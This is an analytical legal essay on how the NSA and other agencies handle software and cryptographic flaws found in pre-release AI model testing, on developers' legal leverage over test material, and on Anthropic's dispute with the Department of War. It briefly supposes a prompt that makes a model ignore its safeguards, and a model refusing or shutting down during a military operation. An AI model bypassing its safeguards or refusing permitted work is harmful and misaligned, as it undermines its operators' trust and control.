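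The board has members from the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, as well as the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Management and Budget. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department's delegation, and CAISI is part of Commerce. The parent departments of both American testers therefore have a say, but the software's maker and the AI developer do not.

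The default is disclosure, unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Agencies have to weigh four groups of considerations:

- Defense: how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a repair.
- Operations: how useful the flaw is against important targets, whether another method would work as well, and whether disclosure would expose intelligence sources or methods.
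- Business: what would happen to the government's relations with industry if its knowledge of the flaw became public.
- Foreign relations: the same question about other countries.

The board can also choose something in between. It may tell users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, warn allied governments in secret, limit how American agencies use the flaw, or inform the vendor indirectly.

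The NSA has more influence over this process than its place in one delegation suggests. It runs the secretariat and probably finds more flaws than most other members. It also decides which of its own discoveries meet the entry test, and the board cannot vote on flaws it isn't told about.

### What the reporting statute requires

No revised charter is public. The reporting statute, section 3316a of title 50 of the U.S. Code, still refers to the 2017 document "or any successor document". The White House cybersecurity coordinator originally chaired the board. That post was eliminated in 2018, but the charter provides for an equivalent successor.

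The statute requires the Director of National Intelligence to give the congressional intelligence committees a classified report every year. The report must state how many flaws the agencies submitted, how many of those they disclosed, and how many they excluded from review, by category. An unclassified appendix must give the number disclosed and the number that makers are known to have patched. Since 2022 the Director has had to publish the appendix.

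The journalist Kim Zetter reported on the first such figures in February 2025. The government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that it reconsidered from earlier years. The number it kept was not public, and the statute doesn't require it to be.

If an intelligence agency significantly changes how it chooses which flaws to submit, it must tell the committees within 30 days. It does not have to announce the change, so the NSA could have new rules, unknown to the public, for flaws that AI models find. The duty covers only how an agency chooses what to submit, so a change in how the board votes would not trigger it.

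This is a law about reporting. It leaves the presumption in favor of disclosure to the charter, which a president can change without Congress.

### Does a flaw from a model test count as newly discovered?

If an NSA employee runs the test, the flaw probably counts as "newly discovered" under the charter. The term covers any exploitable flaw that the government discovers after February 16, 2010, whether a person or a program finds it, if neither the vendor nor the public knows about it.

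The answer is less certain if the developer's own researchers find the flaw and then brief the NSA, and no public decision settles it. The definition refers to flaws that the government "discovers", which might leave out flaws found by others. But the charter's statement of purpose covers cases in which the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw. The better reading is that flaws found by others are also subject to review, both because of that wording and because an agency could otherwise avoid review by having outsiders do its searching.

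Under the charter, a flaw counts as "publicly known" once the vendor knows about it, even if nobody else does. So if the AI developer reports a bug to Microsoft before it briefs the NSA, the board does not review it, and the charter does not forbid the NSA to use the bug before Microsoft repairs it. The repair may take a while. In the recording ProPublica heard, a Microsoft manager described the company's engineers as in "a mad dash" to keep up with what Mythos was finding.

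Flaws found in open, unclassified, government-sponsored research are also exempt from review, although the agency must still notify the secretariat. Some of CAISI's work might qualify, but the NSA's classified benchmark would not.

The process is harder to apply to weaknesses in the AI model itself. Suppose a tester finds a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. If the NSA tells the developer, the process is unnecessary. If the NSA wants to keep the flaw secret because a foreign ministry uses the same model, it ought to submit the flaw to the process. But the charter excludes some kinds of misuse of a product's ordinary features, and the NSA could argue that a cleverly worded prompt falls under that exclusion. The testing order would not settle whether the NSA must tell the developer, since developers receive the results only "as appropriate".

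A process that led to 39 disclosures in a year must also cope with models that can find 231 serious bugs in one product in a month. Many of the bugs that models report turn out not to be exploitable, but somebody still has to check them. In September 2026, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, who ran cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, argued in *After the Flood* that the process must change to handle the coming flood of AI-discovered flaws.

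### When an agreement keeps a flaw out of the process

The charter has an exception that could cover much of what a model test reveals. Sensitive operations and agreements with foreign or private partners, such as nondisclosure agreements, may restrict what the government can do with a flaw. An agency lists such flaws internally and reports them to the board's chair instead of submitting them for a decision. The other members learn only how many there are. The details are in a classified annex.

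A private agreement had this effect in 2016, before the present charter, when the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, said the bureau had not bought the rights to the technical details and so did not know enough to submit the flaw for review. Apple did not learn what the flaw was.

Executive Order 14409 calls for nondisclosure terms between the government and AI developers. A developer would want these terms to cover everything its model produces, since the outputs show what the model can do. But if the terms cover a flaw in somebody else's software, the NSA could list the flaw as subject to a partner agreement and never submit it to the board. The software's maker might then remain unprotected because the AI developer had asked for confidentiality.

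The exception removes the review but does not authorize anyone to exploit the flaw. A developer could also avoid the problem by adding a sentence to the agreement stating that nothing in it prevents or delays a report to the maker of the affected software. If the developer runs the test on its own servers and can read the logs, it may be able to make that report itself.

### Does the clearinghouse commit the NSA to disclose?

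The Treasury-led clearinghouse in section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 exists to get flaws repaired, but the order does not require the NSA to hand over the flaws it finds. The White House also wanted the clearinghouse to coordinate scanning, so that searchers do not interfere with one another, and to prioritize repairs. The AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

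The administration launched it in July as Gold Eagle, which coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. In August, CISA and the Treasury introduced a reporting tool that is supposed to spot duplicate reports and help confirm flaws, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises overblown but said the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

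The NSA can therefore take part in Gold Eagle and still send its own discoveries through the equities process, or use an exception to keep them out of that process. The order preserves the agencies' existing authority and gives software makers no right they could enforce.

A clearinghouse that collects unrepaired flaws from many companies would also be valuable to an agency that breaks into networks, and section 2(d) does not bar participants from using what they learn there. The risk is visible in China, which since 2021 has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council found in 2023 that these reports were reaching China's main civilian intelligence service. Gold Eagle is voluntary, so American companies can at least ask for a limit on use before they contribute, though no such limit is public.

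### The encryption discoveries of 2026

The most serious known case concerns what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the NSA and CAISI about the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so. The talks had begun by the summer and stayed secret for months. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

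On December 2 the government publicly urged organizations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers. Eight companies, including Google, endorsed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI explained part of the reason in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these did not affect the government's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They were not publishing their methods. Both companies planned to move their own systems to the new ciphers by mid-2027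 instead of several years later.

The NSA replied to the reports on December 8. "The NSA is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports," it told Lotz (2026), who quoted the statement in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. The agency described its work with the companies as a common defense against foreign intelligence services. The statement does not quite deny the reports, because VandeHei had written that "the Trump administration" made the request, and an agency can ask for a pause in one line of research without thinking that it is slowing technology in general. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research.

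The government may have been able to do no more than ask. Executive Order 14409 does not authorize a licensing system, and under the general order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. It can classify its own notes of a briefing, but not a company's independent mathematics. The government was in a similar position in 1981, after the NSA had become worried about academic work on ciphers. A study group of mostly academics recommended that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers before publication, and the NSA could ask for changes but not insist on them. An AI company in 2026 has more to fear from refusing than those researchers did, as June's export controls on Anthropic showed.

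### What law governed the NSA's use of the discoveries?

Very little public law limited what the NSA could do with what the companies told it. The Defense Department's manual protects the researchers' names, but not a weakness in a cipher, because that doesn't identify anyone. FISA's exception for communications-security vulnerabilities concerns intercepted messages, and the companies volunteered this information. The terms on use and nondisclosure in Executive Order 14409 apply to access to a model. They may not have covered the briefing, because the companies' own researchers did the testing and reported the results. Anthropic and OpenAI may have had separate agreements with the government that covered it.

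That leaves the equities process, which is poorly suited to ciphers. Its charter clearly anticipates them, since an agency that discovers a weakness in a cryptographic function the NSA has certified or approved must report it to the NSA, which then submits it to the process. So even if the companies had told only CAISI, the discoveries could still have reached the NSA's code-breakers.

But a flaw enters the process only if it is exploitable and unknown to the vendor. The companies believed an attack was plausible with enough computing power, which may not make the flaw exploitable. A public cipher also has no ordinary vendor. The nearest equivalent might be NIST, which sets the government's encryption standards. CAISI is part of NIST, so the NSA could argue that the "vendor" already knew. The NSA could also avoid the process through the exception for private agreements. Whether anyone submitted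 the discoveries to the board is not public.

The government's warning of December 2 closely resembles one of the charter's intermediate options, since it told users how to protect themselves without describing the weaknesses. It is good evidence that the defensive side of the NSA had influence, but it does not rule out intelligence use. A software patch gradually deprives spies of a flaw, whereas new ciphers protect only new messages, and the NSA may keep encrypted intercepts for as long as they are useful in code-breaking. If the companies' mathematics leads to a practical attack, the agency could use it on years of stored foreign messages even after everybody has changed ciphers.

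No public evidence shows that the NSA has done this. None of the public rules would have required it to ask the companies first.

### GCHQ's process

GCHQ published its own equities process in November 2018. It also presumes disclosure, but GCHQ makes most of the decisions internally.

| Step | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who submits a flaw | Any federal agency that learns of one | GCHQ, including its defensive arm, the NCSC |
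| Who considers it first | Agencies with an interest in the flaw | A technical panel of experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC |
| Who decides if they disagree | A board of ten departments and agencies | GCHQ's Equity Board, under a senior official who usually comes from the NCSC |
| Where a dispute can go next | The National Security Council's committees and the president | The NCSC's chief executive and, in exceptional cases, GCHQ's director and the Foreign Secretary |
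| Main criteria | Defensive, operational, commercial and diplomatic interests | Whether a repair is possible, how much intelligence needs the flaw, and the risk to defense |
| How often they reconsider a flaw they keep | Every year | At least every 12 months |
| What falls outside | Flaws under partner agreements or from sensitive operations, and flaws the vendor knows about | Flaws that a partner has already considered and shared, flaws in products that makers no longer support, and products that are insecure by design |

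The British process gives more power to defenders, because the chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm, oversees it and considers the hard cases. The American process gives a say to departments that do no spying, such as the Treasury, which is concerned with risks to banks. No civilian department has a permanent seat on the British board, although other departments can attend when GCHQ needs them. Britain has no equivalent of the American statute that requires yearly figures on the flaws reviewed and disclosed, but the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who heads its surveillance watchdog, oversees the process.

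The British presumption has practical effect. In 2019 the NCSC told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a flaw in older versions of Windows that could have let an attack spread by itself between computers. Microsoft thought the flaw so dangerous that it also repaired versions it had stopped supporting.

The exception for partners matters most for AI. If the NSA learned of a flaw in a model test, decided to keep it and passed it to GCHQ, the British agency would not have to consider it again. The American charter also exempts flaws that a foreign partner shares under restrictions, so each agency can receive a flaw from the other without making a full decision of its own.

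GCHQ's process also does not clearly cover the civilian AI Security Institute. If a model the institute is testing reveals a flaw in commercial software, the institute can report it directly to the software's maker. If the institute tells GCHQ, the agency must decide whether to keep the flaw secret. It ought to put the flaw through its process, because the institute is not a partner that has already weighed the same interests.

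### Should they keep any flaws at all?

One argument for keeping some flaws is that foreign governments and terrorists use commercial software, and an agency that discloses every flaw may lose its only way into their systems. Rob Joyce, who ran the process in 2017 and had led the NSA's hacking unit, wanted to keep some for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). Telling a product's maker about a flaw also protects nobody at home if only a hostile army uses the product. And a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, which endangers users who are slow to install it.

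People who would disclose everything answer that an agency cannot keep a flaw to itself. The NSA used a tool that exploited a weakness in Windows for more than five years before losing control of it, according to The Washington Post. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, but many organizations had not installed it when criminals and foreign governments began using the tool that spring. One attack, WannaCry, disrupted hospitals across England. Windows users had carried the risk for years without agreeing to it.

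Much of the disagreement depends on how often someone else finds the same flaw. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discover fewer than 6% of a typical collection in a year, which favors keeping them. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used different data and estimated 15% to 20%.

AI has probably made both estimates too low. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography within a few months of each other, though they have not said whether the weaknesses were the same. A flaw that a model finds in a pre-release test is even less likely to stay secret, because the developer plans to give others the model about 30 days later. Safeguards may stop ordinary customers from getting attacks from the model, but trusted partners will be using it to search for flaws, and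 competitors will soon have similar models. The NSA would therefore be able to use the flaw only briefly, and keeping it secret would deny other people a month in which they could have repaired their systems. The presumption in favor of disclosure should be especially hard to overcome for these flaws.

Ciphers are different because replacing one takes years. If the companies had published their methods in the summer, foreign governments could have started work on an attack long before most users could switch. Even someone who opposes keeping any software flaw secret could accept secrecy about the method here, if the government warned users promptly. The companies and the government took several months to warn them. They may have spent some of that time checking the mathematics and preparing guidance, but the NSA, which took part in discussions about the timing, also had an intelligence interest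 in users changing their ciphers later.

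## What holds the NSA to a company's terms?

Outside intelligence law, probably only a signed agreement can stop the NSA from using a company's test material for its own purposes. Even with one, a company that won in court would usually get money, and the NSA could keep the files. Federal trade secret laws mostly punish officials for disclosing secrets and do little about the use of those secrets inside the government.

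To test all of these rules, suppose a developer gave the NSA technical documents on September 1, 2026, as part of the 30 days of early access. The documents explain how the company trains its model and how the model's safeguards work. After the 30 days, the NSA keeps the documents, and its staff use them to build the agency's own tools. They don't show the documents to anyone outside the agency. The company finds out and objects.

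### The promise in Executive Order 14409

Section 3(b)(ii) of the White House order instructs the officials who designed the testing framework to include "appropriate" requirements on use and nondisclosure. They answer to the president for that, not to the developer. They could have required testers to use the documents only for the test, which would settle the developer's case, but they could also have decided that any lawful government use was appropriate.

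Section 5(c) rules out a lawsuit based on the order itself by providing that the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party" against the government or its employees. Presidents put this sentence in nearly every executive order, and courts generally follow it. If the framework limited use and the NSA ignored the limit, the president could discipline the Director, but could also change the framework.

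The framework may have led to a binding contract. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the companies at the White House meeting in August agreed to the proposed arrangement. Whether the government is also bound depends on what they agreed to. If the arrangement only describes how officials intend to run a program, it is a policy. It is a contract if both sides meant to bind themselves, each gave something in return, the terms were definite, and the official who agreed had actual authority to commit the government.

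Companies often overlook the last condition. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has promised more than the law allowed. An assurance from a White House aide would therefore give a developer little protection, but a contract signed by an NSA contracting officer could give it much more. Section 5(c) would not defeat such a contract, because the developer's rights would come from the contract, not the order.

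In June, before officials had finished the framework, law firms warned clients that these terms were still open. Ropes & Gray advised developers to closely examine the protections for intellectual property before opting in. Davis Wright Tremaine said the order left several questions unanswered, including what legal and confidentiality protections would apply during early access.

### What kind of agreements are they?

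No agreement between the NSA and a developer on pre-release testing is public. More is known about the agreements of CAISI, the civilian testing center. In 2024, CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI on how it would get access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. By May 2026, when CAISI signed agreements with three more developers, it had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan, NIST announced. The renegotiated agreements may have a different legal form.

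A memorandum of understanding often only states what two parties intend to do, but its title doesn't determine whether it is binding. In *Total Medical Management v. United States* (1997), a federal appeals court treated memoranda between the military and a health company as contracts, although it refused to enforce them because their payment terms broke the government's rules. A memorandum could therefore bind the NSA if it contained a definite promise about use and was signed by someone with authority. Many memoranda state that they create no legal obligations, and a developer that signed one of those would have to trust the agency to keep its promises.

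The better-known alternative is a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and intellectual property, but not money, to joint research with a company. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced one with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for secure computation between organizations. OpenMined does not develop frontier models, and there is no public evidence that a developer has submitted a model for testing under a CRADA. The NSA's technology transfer program signs CRADAs, so the agency could offer one.

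The statute would protect the developer in two ways. The laboratory must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information obtained from its partner. It may also withhold information that the joint research produces, which could include findings about the model, from public release for up to five years. Neither protection stops the laboratory from using the information, so neither would help the developer whose documents the NSA turned into tools.

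A CRADA could leave the developer worse off in one respect. The company may keep title to inventions its employees make under the agreement, but in exchange it normally gives the government a free and irrevocable license to use them for "research or other Government purposes". The license does not cover a training method the company invented beforehand. But if its engineers devised a better safeguard during the joint work, in response to the testers' findings, the government could probably use it indefinitely.

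A CRADA does give a company a contract it can enforce. In *Spectrum Sciences v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims held that the Air Force had breached a CRADA by releasing a company's confidential data on equipment for assembling munitions. Our developer could bring a similar claim if its agreement also restricted use, and the parties are free to add that restriction.

### Laws against disclosure

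The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for a federal employee, without legal authorization, to publish, divulge, disclose or "make known" trade secrets learned on the job. An offender faces up to a year in prison and must lose the job. The Act does not cover an NSA employee who only uses a company's document to build a tool. A prosecutor could argue that an employee who passes the document to a colleague makes the secret known, but that case would be difficult to win if the colleague had an official reason to see it.

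The Act would matter more if the NSA gave the tool to a contractor that competes with the developer, and the tool revealed the training method. Even then, the developer could not sue under the Act, because the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that it gives companies no right of action. Companies can still ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information.

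Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a developer can sue a competitor that uses its stolen training method to build a product, and a court can order the competitor to stop. But Congress exempted "any otherwise lawful activity" of a government entity, so a developer suing the NSA would first have to show that some other law made the agency's conduct unlawful.

The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, has an exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information now qualifies at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, even if its release would not cause substantial harm. The developer's documents should easily meet that test.

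The exemption keeps the documents from competitors and journalists who ask for them, but it does not limit the agency that already has them. It also covers only information "obtained from a person", so it may not cover findings that NSA staff produced. The NSA would probably rely on classification to withhold those.

### The 2015 law that limits use

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does contain a purpose limitation. Congress wanted companies to tell the government about cyberattacks without worrying that officials would use the information for something else. Under 6 U.S.C. 1504, federal agencies may keep, share and use what companies provide under the Act solely for:

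- protecting information systems from threats and flaws
- identifying a threat, its source or a security flaw
- responding to a threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm
- responding to a serious threat to a child
- preventing or prosecuting certain crimes, including computer fraud, espionage and trade-secret theft.

The rule applies to the NSA as to any other agency. Congress was wary of the NSA in particular, so it made the Department of Homeland Security the main recipient of the information and barred the president from giving that job to the Defense Department, "including the National Security Agency". The NSA still gets much of the information, because the Act requires officials to pass it on quickly to several departments.

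The Act covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a security flaw or a method of defeating a security control. A description of how a company trains its model is neither. A developer's report that a certain prompt gets past its safeguards probably qualifies as an indicator, as does a flaw in another company's software. If the NSA used such a report to build a tool for spying on a foreign ministry, it would have trouble justifying this under the Act's list of permitted uses, unless it could say that the spying protected American systems.

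The company must also provide the information under the Act, for a cybersecurity purpose. A finding that NSA staff make themselves doesn't qualify, because no company provided it. If a developer mixes a report of a flaw into a large package of test documents, others could dispute whether the Act applies. The developer could reduce that risk by sending the report separately and labeling it. Ropes & Gray similarly advised participants in the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws to confirm that the Act's protections cover what they exchange.

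The Act may also have covered the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the government in 2026. A flawed cipher fits the Act's definition of a security vulnerability quite well. If the companies made their reports under the Act, the NSA could use them to get systems repaired, but would find it much harder to justify using them to read foreign messages. Neither company has said whether it relied on the Act.

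Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years. It lapsed on October 1, 2025, during a government shutdown. Congress revived it that November, with a new expiry date of January 30, 2026, and later extended it to September 30, 2026. Information shared after that date has the Act's protection only if Congress has renewed the Act again. The limits continue to apply to anything shared earlier, even after the Act expires, so a flaw report that our developer sent on September 1 would keep its protection.

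A company can't sue the government for breaking the limit. The Act instead calls for sanctions against employees who knowingly misuse the information.

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 similarly protects information about the security of critical infrastructure that a company voluntarily submits to the Department of Homeland Security with an express request for protection. Officials may not use it for other purposes without the company's written consent, except in criminal cases and disclosures to Congress. The Act might protect a report of a flaw in software that runs power stations, but it would not cover training documents that a developer sent directly to the NSA.

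### Money for a broken promise

If no statute forbids what the NSA did, the developer can argue that the government must pay for it. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property.

Monsanto made pesticides, and could not sell them without giving health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA used such data when it considered applications from competitors, and the law let it publish some of the data. Whether this was a taking depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

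- Before October 1972, the law promised nothing specific, so Monsanto had no reasonable basis for expecting the EPA to keep its data secret or not to use it. There was no taking.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, the law explicitly promised confidentiality and restricted the use of the data for competitors' applications. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After September 1978, the law told companies in advance how the EPA could use and disclose their data. A company that submitted it anyway, to get permission to sell its product, had accepted those terms.

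Monsanto argued that the Trade Secrets Act was itself a promise. The Court disagreed, partly because the Act does not assure companies that agencies will not use their data internally.

Our developer's case therefore depends on the unpublished framework and on anything the developer signed. If the government promised in writing to use the documents only for the test, the developer would be in the position Monsanto was in from 1972 to 1978. If the framework warned that the government could use submissions for national security, the developer would be in Monsanto's later position, and it would have a weaker excuse than Monsanto because it could have released its model without submitting anything. If the terms don't mention use, the developer probably loses too.

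Even with a promise, the developer would have to show that it lost something. A trade secret is valuable mainly because it gives its owner an advantage over competitors, and the EPA's use of Monsanto's data helped competitors directly. The NSA does not sell AI models, and its tools leave the developer's method as secret and as profitable as before. The claim would be much stronger if the NSA had built something it would otherwise have bought from the developer, or if a competitor's engineers had worked on the tool.

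A contract claim fits the facts better, and courts usually prefer one when the company's rights come from an agreement. The developer would have to prove only that the NSA broke a promise not to use the documents this way. To get more than a token sum, it would also have to prove a loss. A court might award the price of a license for that use. The developer would normally have six years to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government.

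In an ordinary contract case, that court can award only money, so it cannot order the NSA to delete the documents or stop using the tools. Federal district courts generally will not order the government to perform a contract either. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court also refused to block the EPA's program, because the company could seek compensation afterwards.

The best precedent for a court order is *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982). Megapulse, which made navigation equipment, wanted to stop the Coast Guard from releasing its technical data. The federal appeals court in Washington let it ask a district court for an order because its claim rested on property rights and the Trade Secrets Act, not on its contract. But Megapulse was trying to prevent disclosure, and a developer that objected only to internal use would probably have no statute to rely on.

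A developer also needs a contract with the government itself, but some sell through intermediaries instead. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's special models for national security through other companies' platforms since March 2025. Those companies had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. A developer in that position can usually sue the intermediary for a breach, but not the government.

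The developer could also sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but only for money. The Act allows some suits against the government for wrongs under state law, and state trade-secret laws cover improper use. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), the appeals court in Washington allowed a drug maker to sue after the Food and Drug Administration put the company's trade secrets on a website. The government is immune when officials exercise policy discretion, but the agency had no discretion to break the Trade Secrets Act. Without a similar ban on internal use, the NSA could claim that immunity.

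Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the owner of a patent or copyright can claim "reasonable and entire compensation" when the government uses the invention or copies the work without permission, but cannot get an injunction. Developers tend to keep their training methods secret rather than patent them, and copyright protects the text of a document but not the method it describes. Our developer could therefore claim for the extra copies that NSA staff made of its documents, but not for the tools they built from the ideas in them. Whether copyright protects model weights is uncertain, since no person wrote the numbers.

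The damages a company wins from the government can be small. The German company Bitmanagement sued after the U.S. Navy copied its software onto several hundred thousand computers. An appeals court held the government liable in 2021. The Court of Federal Claims then based damages on how much the Navy had actually used the program and awarded $154,400, far less than the company had sought.

### Anthropic's limits on the Department of War

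The only major dispute over a developer's use limits concerned a model the government was using, not material from a test. Anthropic had loosened its usage policy for the Department of War to allow work such as foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but kept two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model.

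In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. If the company refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might force it to provide its models without the bans by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defense. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the dispute as a return of the tensions over Project Maven, the military AI program that Google left after employees protested in 2018.

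Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth excluded it from the department's supply chain under two different statutes. The company challenged each one in a different court:

| | District court in San Francisco, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No. The statute concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system. | Yes, by two votes to one. A company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. |
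| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it, which violated the First Amendment | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The exclusion stands |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the other ruling on the narrower statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the broader statute's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". An excerpt in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows that the timing persuaded him on the constitutional claim. Anthropic had argued publicly for AI safety for years without losing business, and the department acted only when contract negotiations failed.

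Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 Act at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, similarly complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that a law against foreign espionage has become a way to pressure American suppliers.

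On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

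Neither court decided whether Anthropic could have enforced its two bans, because the litigation was about what the government could do to a company that insisted on them. But the department negotiated for months to remove the bans, which suggests it thought they had some force. The dispute also showed that Anthropic did not know how the department used its model, and a developer would know even less about what NSA staff did with a copy of its documents.

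The September ruling would not easily justify excluding a company for limiting the use of test documents. The majority was concerned that Anthropic could train later versions of Claude to refuse tasks the military needed, and a promise not to reuse a document gives the developer no such control over the NSA's systems. The ruling on speech is more worrying for developers. If the department treats unrestricted use of test material as essential and drops a company for refusing to allow it, the company would struggle to show that the government was punishing its opinions.

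### Why the government resists limits

Hegseth objected mainly to a private company having a veto over military decisions. The law already limits what the department may do, and in his view elected leaders and the people they appoint should decide everything else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions. He argued that the law on surveillance was written before AI made it possible to analyze so much information about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

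The department also feared that a model would fail at a bad moment. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, said Anthropic had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. He was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Bot Mutiny noted that media reports Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

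The two courts viewed this risk differently. The district court found that Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The appeals court said the department needs new versions, which Anthropic trains, and cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". It took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect", quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), of a constrained model shutting down during an operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) likewise argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

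A single rule of "any lawful use" is also much easier to follow than a different set of bans for every supplier. The department buys AI through many contractors, and the appeals court accepted that checking each of their uses of Claude would cause delay and expense.

Most of these reasons are weaker for test documents. No operation fails because an analyst may not open a developer's file, and the NSA can keep the file apart from its other work. But the agency would still have some good objections. It could not ask a developer's permission for a secret use without revealing it. Its staff might build a similar tool independently and then be accused of copying. And if a document showed that a foreign government was about to attack a power grid with the model, few people would want the NSA to wait for the company's lawyers before acting on it.

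### Who has the stronger hand?

NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security, strengthens the government's position. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) explains that agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the national security agencies rely on, or prevent its use.

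An agency can end a contract "for convenience", usually paying for the work already done, or "for default", which treats the company as having broken the contract and can make it pay for a replacement. The law firm reads the memorandum as directed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A developer that asks the NSA to return its test documents is not obviously doing anything the memorandum condemns, but one with large defense contracts might still decide that a clause about documents is not worth the risk.

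Davis Wright Tremaine raised the possibility that officials would use the early-access review to win concessions. A company weeks away from a major release has little time for a long negotiation over terms, and its competitors may be less demanding. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon collapsed.

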